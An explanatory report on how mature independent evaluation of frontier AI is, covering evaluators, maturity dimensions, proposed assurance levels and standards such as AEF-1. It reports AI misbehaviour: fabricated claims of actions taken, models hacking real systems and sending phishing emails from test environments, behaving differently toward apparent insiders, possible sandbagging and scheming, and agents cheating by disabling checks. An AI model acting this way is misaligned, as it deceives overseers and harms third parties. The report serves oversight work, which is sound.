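# How mature is independent evaluation of frontier AI systems?

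## What outside evaluation of frontier AI is, and how its maturity is judged

Independent evaluation of frontier AI is the testing or review of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and of the companies that develop them, by organisations outside those companies. These organisations include nonprofits, commercial firms and government bodies. They usually test a model shortly before or after its release. Since 2026 a few have also examined how developers use their own models internally. The work is largely voluntary, so the developer chooses which evaluators get access and strongly influences the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it is at most a year behind the best available performance on a wide range of general benchmarks. The paper estimates that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes have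 only a few hundred full-time staff working on such models.

### Why outsiders test what developers have already tested

Developers test their own models, usually with more staff, more computing power and better access than any outsider has. They publish some of the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's properties and risks. The case for outside evaluation starts with the developer's stake in the results. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a nearly finished model may have to delay the product while its competitors go ahead, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability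 Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example from aviation. Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself by the time two crashes had killed 346 people.

Even a scrupulous developer would gain something from outside evaluation. People who work closely together come to share assumptions, and an outsider with different tools may look where they did not. For example, the nonprofit Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release and found that it persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken to fulfil a user's request. Some of the necessary expertise is also scarce, such as the virology needed to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, working out a realistic path to an attack often requires highly sensitive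 information about methods and likely attackers, which state bodies are better placed to use.

The direct evidence that outside tests make models safer is encouraging but thin. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers then dealt with before release. These cases prove that outsiders can find faults, but how many they missed is unknown, since the worst behaviour seen in a test is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. The AI Security Institute accordingly warned against reading its results as a certificate that a system is safe, saying the science was too young.

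### Evaluation, verification and audit

Evaluation means measuring a system or a practice. For example, the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release to learn about the model, regardless of what OpenAI had said about it.

Verification means checking whether a developer's claim is true, so the claim must be specific enough to check. In March 2026, for example, METR published an external review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the company's argument and the evidence for it.

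An audit is a structured review that does both, using information the public cannot see. The line between a thorough verification and an audit is still unclear. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing in their sense does not yet exist, but they also count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which followed a few months later, is a fuller example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier engagements had allowed. METR used this access to judge whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without the company's control.

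### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It measures what agents can do and, more recently, whether they might act in ways no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain such behavior. METR gets most of its funding from donations and also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it significant free access to their models.

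Apollo Research tests mainly for deception, especially scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Donors, including Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*), paid for its early work. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that it had raised money from venture investors. Philanthropy still supports part of its research. A separate product arm builds tools for monitoring AI agents and is looking for its first customers among companies at the forefront of developing or using agents. Some of these may well be companies whose models Apollo evaluates, a tie that matters when reading its results. One of its three directors is independent of the company and its funders and has a mandate to put the mission first.

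SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. According to SecureBio, its best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers the tacit knowledge of laboratory work, and its newer benchmarks give agents tasks to complete. The AI Safety Fund has given it a grant for such evaluations, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation also gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's other arm, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio says the grant can pay only for detection and that the team evaluating models has its own leadership and budget. That separation is a real safeguard, although both teams still belong to one organisation.

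Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a commercial firm that tests how far models could assist cyberattacks and how well they withstand attacks on themselves. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million in funding, with the venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint as lead investors, and millions in yearly revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government have all worked with the firm. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real companies' systems from one of its test environments, which had live internet access even though the models had been told they were in a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and that the public learned of the cases one company at a time until September. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents,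 won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August the firm would not tell a reporter whether the fault had affected other clients.

Transluce is a nonprofit that builds AI tools for examining the behaviour of other AI systems, the records of what agents did, and the internal workings of models. Most of its funding is philanthropic, and Transluce said in a fundraising appeal that about 20% was earned revenue. It also set up the AI Evaluator Forum, a group in which evaluators agree on shared standards.

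The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded directorate of the British science and technology department. It tests models for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, effects on people's beliefs and wellbeing, the ability to act without human oversight, and the strength of their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with perhaps 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. In an accident during one of its cyber tests, which allowed internet access, agents acted against real people; Martin writes that one model sent phishing emails to software developers. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

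Public funding makes an evaluator independent of the AI companies but exposes it to politics. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is publicly funded but receives far less than its British counterpart. Like the British institute, it has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By the autumn it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that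 the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Academics and interest groups audited narrower algorithms long before most of these bodies existed. In 2023 METR was still the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and already had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Giving What We Can. The British institute dates its work from November 2023. In its first year it published test results for four large language models, ran several pre-release tests and agreed to test jointly with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 governments also formed an international network of such institutes, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 before release, and Transluce opened. Outside testers had few common rules. At the October 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that to disclose a flaw in an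 AI system he would, in effect, write a paper and post it online. Many speakers there wanted legal protection for outside testers, standard procedures and shared terminology.

### Nine dimensions of maturity

Brundage and colleagues supplied much of that terminology in January 2026. An appendix to their paper assesses the field along nine dimensions, while the main text has seven. The paper's nearly fifty authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the criteria come partly from evaluators themselves. The table below takes its dimensions from the paper and gives a question for each that readers can ask about any engagement.

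| Dimension | What it covers | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | What the public learns about the test, its methods and its results | Could a reader tell from the published account what the evaluators did and what they could not do? |
| Access | What the evaluators could see, use and change | What could they examine that a paying customer could not? |
| Rigour | The effort and soundness of the methods | Did they have the time and tools to bring out the model's full ability? |
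| Standardisation | Shared rules for tests, contracts and reports | Did the work follow a published standard that other evaluators use? |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether assessment keeps pace with changes to the system | Which change would make the result out of date, and who would notice? |
| Scope | The risks, and the parts of the company, under examination | Did the work stop at the model, or take in safeguards and internal use? |
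| Scale | How many developers and systems undergo outside assessment | Do the developer's competitors face the same scrutiny? |
| Independence | The evaluator's freedom to reach and publish an unwelcome finding | What would the evaluator lose by publishing one? |
| Ecosystem maturity | The number, range and coordination of capable evaluators | If this evaluator had declined, who else could have done the work? |

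Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model operates, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before an answer). White-box access opens the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set in training). Brundage and colleagues add a category they call "outside-the-box", which covers things like training data, internal documents and versions of the model that do not refuse harmful requests. An evaluator may have extensive outside-the-box access without access to the weights.

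The length of a test is a useful first indication of its rigour. The AI Security Institute describes a light tier of automated tests that takes a few days to run, a standard tier that takes one to two weeks and includes some expert probing, and an elevated tier that can last several weeks and may include trials with human participants. It has low confidence in the light tier because quick tests may fail to draw out what a model can do. Drawing out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and it matters most when the result is reassuring, because the model may have failed a task either from lack of ability or because the testers had too little time.

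An evaluator that takes no fee may still not be fully independent, because it needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model and may soften a finding to keep that goodwill. The harm that a test itself can do fits none of the nine headings well. After the incidents of 2026, a reader judging rigour could reasonably also ask whether anyone had checked that the test environment was closed.

An evaluation can be strong on some dimensions and weak on others, as two invented cases show. In the first, a developer gives four chemists six weeks with a model, including access to its chain of thought and a version that never refuses. They find that it can guide a novice through a hard step in making a toxin. Their contract lets the developer decide what to publish, and the system card says only that outside experts tested the model for chemical risks. Access and rigour were good, but reporting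 and independence were poor. In the second, a university group buys an ordinary subscription after the release, spends two days on a similar test, finds nothing and publishes every prompt and score. Nobody could have suppressed the group's work and anyone can check it, but its conclusion is wrong. Averaging ratings across the dimensions would make the two evaluations look alike, so it is better to judge each dimension separately.

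### Testing a system and assessing a risk culture

Brundage and colleagues apply their nine dimensions to the assessment of technical systems. They leave out the assessment of a company's risk culture and internal processes, for which they knew of no established precedent in AI. Risk culture means the shared habits and incentives that determine how people in an organisation notice, report and act on risk. An evaluator can ask a model the same question many times, and a second evaluator with the same access can repeat the test, whereas evidence about culture comes from sources such as interviews and records of past decisions. People may also behave differently when an assessor is in the room.

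Widening the scope of a test does not close this gap. An evaluator may examine a developer's safeguards, its internal use of models and its written procedure for approving a release, and still not know whether managers would listen to an engineer who objected just before a launch. Boeing had such a procedure, and some of its employees were assigned to represent the aviation regulator's interests inside the company. In internal surveys, 39% of them perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern.

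## The AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale for audits

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, are four grades for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They are meant to distinguish an audit based on three weeks of sending questions to a model from one based on two years inside the company, even if both reach the conclusion that the developer manages its risks well. A high grade does not mean the conclusion is favorable, since an auditor could report with a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

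The proposal appeared with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank led by Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving and Halcyon Futures, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check against. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, adds that no donor provides more than half of the funding and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models. AVERI wants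 to run a few pilot audits but does not intend to run audits as a business.

### Judging a company by one of its parts

The levels are based on an idea that Brundage and colleagues call the abstraction error. An auditor makes this error by treating a correct finding about one part of a company as true of the whole.

This can happen because the auditor looked at the most visible system. A developer has many others, including unfinished models, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. It can also happen because the system changed after the test. Even with the same model, the old result may no longer hold if the company has connected it to a new tool or loosened a filter.

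Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the harm when software chains many of its actions together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low. Finally, a company may secure its model weights poorly even if it protects its public product well. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

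Their remedy is to audit the whole company: its models and the software around them, its governance, and its computing hardware. Hardware matters because computing power that nobody can account for may have been used for a model the auditor doesn't know about.

### The four levels

In an **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** audit, the auditor examines one system, usually for a few weeks and at most for a few months. It sends inputs to several versions of the model, reads the chain of thought, and can switch off the filters that block harmful requests and answers. It also sees a few internal documents about the system and interviews key staff. It relies on written statements for the rest, including how the company trained the model, and largely takes them at face value. This audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents.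 It would miss abilities that require sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000, with very high uncertainty.

An **AAL-2** audit provides moderate assurance. It takes months and covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices. The auditor gets gray-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and information on past incidents. It interviews staff in several departments and reads the company's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for signs that the model underperformed on purpose, and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. The conclusions now rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathered itself. The auditor still assumes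 that the areas it did not sample resemble those it did, and that the company is not actively deceiving it. It could catch carelessness or selective use of favourable results, but probably not a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, and the lead auditor stays for years. The auditor has white-box access to all models, may examine any system or decision, and reviews major decisions as they happen. Tamper-resistant records of computing power should reveal any large undisclosed training run. Most concealment would fail, but the auditor still has to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Someone who believed the company would exploit any opening to cheat would therefore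 not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

**AAL-4, very high assurance.** Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety. Several independently chosen teams would monitor the company continuously and make unannounced inspections. Chips would produce signed evidence of their own configuration, and inspectors would destroy a sample of them to look for tampering. Employees could earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. The auditor could then detect even fairly small secret training runs. The remaining risks would be evasion techniques that nobody had thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might each cost several million dollars a year.

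An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the risk of such deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran.

### Why practice stopped at the first level

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because it closely matches the deepest engagements they knew of, such as those of METR and Apollo Research. Those evaluators tested models through an interface, with access to the chain of thought, model versions that do not refuse requests, and a limited set of internal documents. They also conducted one staff interview and received private assurances from companies on specific points. Most other evaluators had much less access. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum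 for all frontier AI, but concede that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

AAL-2 is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers. These might be defined, for example, as companies that have, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. Their models will probably pose new risks first. AAL-2 audits needed agreed methods and better ways to protect trade secrets, but no new inventions, and the paper projected that they would be feasible by early to mid-2026.

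They guessed at early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, and only if large investments began soon. One difficulty is proving that nothing is missing. For example, an auditor at these levels would need good grounds for thinking that no employee had carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The assurance must also last, but a company can switch off a safety feature in an instant. Finally, the information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to keep secret.

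Some technical remedies exist on a small scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side hide its material from the other during an evaluation, but only on small systems outside normal use. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, would let a company prove a statement about a secret model without revealing anything else about it, but they still take too much computation to be practical at scale.

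A simpler remedy is to put auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at the largest banks and nuclear plants. This part of the plan has moved faster than the rest. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting evaluators with access like an employee's. Having evaluators on site would not by itself amount to AAL-3, which also calls for years of work and authority to examine anything.

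### The gap in January 2026

Brundage and colleagues also compare current practice with their long-term goal on each of the nine dimensions introduced earlier. The table below paraphrases their table and provides a baseline for judging the engagements that came later in the year.

| Dimension | Practice in January 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent; the detail depends on what auditor and developer agree | Rigorous public reports in a standard form, with reasons for any redaction |
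| Access | Mostly what any member of the public has; a few pilots go deeper | Close to that of a trusted internal engineer, in secure environments |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams, and far less than in other safety-critical fields | At least equal to other safety-critical fields |
| Standardisation | Early norms and proposals; a separately negotiated contract each time | Clear professional norms, with consensus and incentives behind them |
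| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots that stay valid for an unknown time | Constant monitoring, with automatic downgrading when a system drifts |
| Scope | Mainly what a model can do | The whole organisation, including security, platform controls and governance |
| Scale | A few developers take part voluntarily | Every frontier developer takes part |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill | Evaluators keep their access and income whatever they find |
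| Ecosystem maturity | A growing but small group of specialised private evaluators and government agencies | Many public and private evaluators, some specialised and some general, who work out best practice together |

The evidence is uneven. Brundage and colleagues drew on published research, system cards, and evaluators' and developers' written accounts of particular tests, and relied on their own experience where nothing was in print. They report, for example, that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, and that developers sometimes substituted a weaker model under heavy load without telling the testers. They knew of no outside test of a Chinese system before its release. The table contains no scores and no count of engagements, so it is more an informed judgement than a measurement. Perhaps only insiders could have made that judgement, since most of the contracts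 are confidential.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that its model "does not materially help a novice build a biological weapon". The auditor and the developer first have to agree on what this means. They might define a novice as someone with no laboratory training, and material help as a clear advantage over people who have only a search engine.

At AAL-1, the auditor could spend three weeks putting its own virology questions to the model, with the safeguards on and then off. If the answers were poor, the auditor could say that it had found no sign of substantial help from this version in the time available. It would be relying on the company's word that customers were getting the same version, and a more skilled tester might have drawn out better answers.

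An AAL-2 auditor could repeat part of the company's trial with novices and read the records of other trials to check whether the company had published only the reassuring one. It could also confirm that the tested model was the one on sale and that managers had followed the release procedure. It would then conclude that the company's evidence held up wherever it had checked. Its sample might still miss another version of the model, such as one trained further on virology for a single customer.

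At AAL-3, the auditor would see every model and its training data. The auditor could extend the conclusion to all of the company's models, and withdraw it if an update changed the result. The company would struggle to hide a trial with bad results. At AAL-4, the auditor could offer the same conclusion to a foreign government that assumed the company was lying.

Even then, the trial might be a poor guide. People who fail at a supervised laboratory exercise might succeed with more time, and a harmless exercise may leave out the hardest steps of making a weapon. Higher assurance levels make the evidence harder to fake and less likely to be incomplete, but they do not improve the science of measuring biological risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat the validity of tests as a separate requirement.

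A model's behaviour can also mislead the auditor. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes work by Transluce in which models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies. An auditor who appeared to be an employee might therefore get more cautious answers than a novice at home would. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months from being able to undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming, but said auditors would eventually have to plan for it.

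### Does one grade hold too much?

On this scale, access, duration, scope, monitoring and the auditor's independence all increase together, but in practice an audit can meet a higher level on some of these than on others. For example, an evaluator might spend three months with an employee's access studying only how a company monitors its own AI agents. The access would be close to AAL-3 and the duration would suit AAL-2, but the scope would be too narrow for either.

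GovAI avoids the problem by treating scope, information gathering, duration, timing, contract terms, disclosure and escalation as separate design questions. Four of its paper's eight authors also co-wrote the AAL proposal. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, likewise treats an auditor's independence, access and methods as distinct. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets minimum requirements instead of a scale, so generous access could not make up for a lack of editorial control.

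The levels also combine an auditor's confidence with the breadth of the audit. An auditor could be almost certain of a narrow fact, such as whether a certain filter was running in a given week, while knowing little about the rest of the company. The distinction between the first two levels is also unclear, because the paper describes AAL-1 access as black-box but includes the chain of thought, which it classifies as gray-box in its list of access types.

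Bundling has some merit because the ingredients depend on one another, and plenty of one may be useless without the others. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, because auditors primarily need access to people. A single grade is also easier for an insurer or a customer to use than seven separate ratings. Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches" and want every audit report to give its scope and exclusions alongside its level. Adding the duration, the access and the contract terms would take only a few more lines and would answer most of the objection.

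### Who would assign a level?

Under the proposal, auditors state the level in their own reports. They would be judging their own work, and might be hoping for another contract from the same company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Government would approve the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

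The scale has a practical problem because its description of AAL-2 calls for an accredited auditor, and the accreditation programme the paper proposes did not yet exist. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* was still arguing for a new institution to handle accreditation and funding. Brundage expects AVERI to do some of the checking of auditors itself, through "soft pressure" and without formal powers.

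Demand for audits may arrive before any of this is settled. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Krywko had found in September that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks of the White House deal, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from a strict answer, but the question is fair. A high grade that nobody had checked could protect AI companies more than people, a risk that the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns of in badly built systems.

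### Does it matter that evaluators helped write it?

The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as employees of UL Solutions, a commercial product-testing firm, and of the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, both of which fund AVERI. Many of these organisations stand to gain work or influence if auditing spreads. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR and Apollo among four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics have also attacked several evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

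None of this refutes the proposal. No author lists a frontier developer as an employer, and the paper puts the best existing work, some of it by the authors' own colleagues, at the lowest level. It also says that an author need not endorse every claim in it. The authors' interests are more likely to have affected where the lowest level was set, which is low enough for METR's earlier review of an Anthropic risk report to count as an audit. It would be useful to have several people with no stake in the result rate the same past engagement and see whether they assign it the same level. Brundage and colleagues already want funders to pay for a similar test of whether auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence.

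## AEF-1 and other published rules for running and reporting outside tests

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a voluntary standard for outside evaluations of AI systems. It covers more basic matters than the AI Assurance Levels do, such as whether the developer controlled the evaluator and who had final approval of the report. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce chairs the forum, and Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, was the standard's lead author.

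A guide by a network of government institutes, a playbook by OpenAI, and a report by the Frontier Model Forum cover some of the same topics as AEF-1. They offer more guidance on how to run a test and less on who should be trusted to run it. None of these documents, including AEF-1, is binding.

### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluator

Under AEF-1, the developer under test must not have organisational or financial control of the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers specific ties, such as an evaluation team member who also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

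SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it meets the main conditions. It sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it reports which arrangement applied. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.

One condition is that evaluators have enough access and resources for the evaluation. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around them.

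Evaluators also need autonomy in their analysis. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and text of its public reports. The developer sees each report before publication and can mark confidential business information for redaction, but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The published report lists the tests, tools, settings and results, as well as which versions of the model SecureBio could use and for how long.

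The main remedy for an evaluation's shortcomings is to disclose them. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge some ability or safeguard, it says so publicly and describes the likely effect on its view of the risk. It also reports whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a similar notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

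Disclosing a problem to readers does not solve it. METR (2026) explained in a note on its test of Claude Mythos 5.1 that it drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Readers can therefore treat the summary more cautiously, but they still don't know what Anthropic changed, if anything.

The AI Evaluator Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. Transluce used the standard for an evaluation concerning mental health, and METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Transluce also plans to use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce chairs the forum and SecureBio co-wrote the standard, so much of the adoption so far is by its makers. Wider use by evaluators who did not help create it would be better evidence that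 the field accepts it.

### Conflicts that the checklist misses

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its employment question covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

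One of METR's evaluators was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the assessment there, but the answer to the employment question was still "No". METR did tell its readers about the talks, in the list of disclosures that Bak-Coleman uses as his source. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI also worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.

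AEF-1 also allows a competitor of the developer under test to control the evaluator. It bars only the developer itself from doing so, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor held. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which took an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

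One could reasonably read AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts as covering a job offer, but people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. Adding a look-back period and a question about job offers would be easy.

The evaluator's wish for future access is harder to deal with, because nearly every evaluator has it and disclosing it tells the reader little. The forum's September 2026 letter on evaluators who work inside companies goes further than a checklist can. It calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering finding, both of which only developers and funders can provide. It also rules out evaluators who have other significant business with the developer.

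### Rules written by governments and developers

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the broadest group of authors, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States. It wants businesses and governments to have measurements they can trust when they adopt AI. Members also have national aims. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests.

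The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading, and it leaves out much of the work on dangerous abilities. It formally excludes tests of AI agents, though the network notes that many of the guide's practices apply to them. It also excludes tests of safeguards, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results.

*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is by OpenAI, whose own models are under test. Much of its advice would make those models look more dangerous, since OpenAI urges evaluators to draw out the strongest performance they can. This makes the advice more credible. Two other points have technical merit but also suit OpenAI. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding product, and warns that giving a simulated attacker too large a budget can overstate a risk.

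The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what the forum's member companies do or have considered. The forum wrote in August 2025 that prescribed standards did not yet exist. It distinguishes between confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them.

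| Document | Access | Independence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Sufficient access and resources, with shortfalls disclosed | No control by the developer; conflicts disclosed | Methods, results and the effect of redactions |
| International Network | Record the model version, its provider and whether safeguards were on | No rules on conflicts of interest | Settings, uncertainty and signs that the model knew it was in a test |
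| OpenAI | Reasoning text supplied where a test needs it | No rules on conflicts of interest | The claim, set-up, budget and validity checks, subject to confidentiality |
| Frontier Model Forum | Replication may need a near-identical model and full documentation | Independence of judgement | Recommendations that help the developer decide |

### What makes a test of an agent rigorous

An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it, which gives the model tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI calls this software the harness. The same model may finish a long task in one harness but not in another.

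A rigorous test therefore starts with a precise claim. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the best harness and a generous budget. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a fixed set of them. METR uses a fixed set to measure an agent's "time horizon", which is the length of task METR predicts the agent will complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human. When METR changed its tasks and software, it retested models to keep the scores comparable.

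The tasks must also be valid, meaning that they measure what the claim is about. Success in cybersecurity exercises where the agent hunts for a hidden "flag" may show that it can attack real systems, or only that it is good at puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that experts review a test's design for such problems, but notes that a review won't catch errors that appear only when the test runs; catching those requires repeating the test.

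A test's result can depend heavily on the model's budget, usually measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. OpenAI reports that in a UK AI Security Institute test of cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who reported the 10-million-token result as the model's limit would have understated its ability.

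Evaluators usually improve their prompts and settings by trial and error. If they tune the prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only once, for the reported result. These shares are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

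Someone then has to read the transcripts, which record what the agent did. Agents sometimes cheat by searching for the answers online or disabling the checks that would catch wrong work. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from such shortcuts, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Reading transcripts can also uncover errors that make an agent look less capable than it is, such as a task that nobody could solve because a file was missing, or a refusal that the scoring software counted as a lack of ability.

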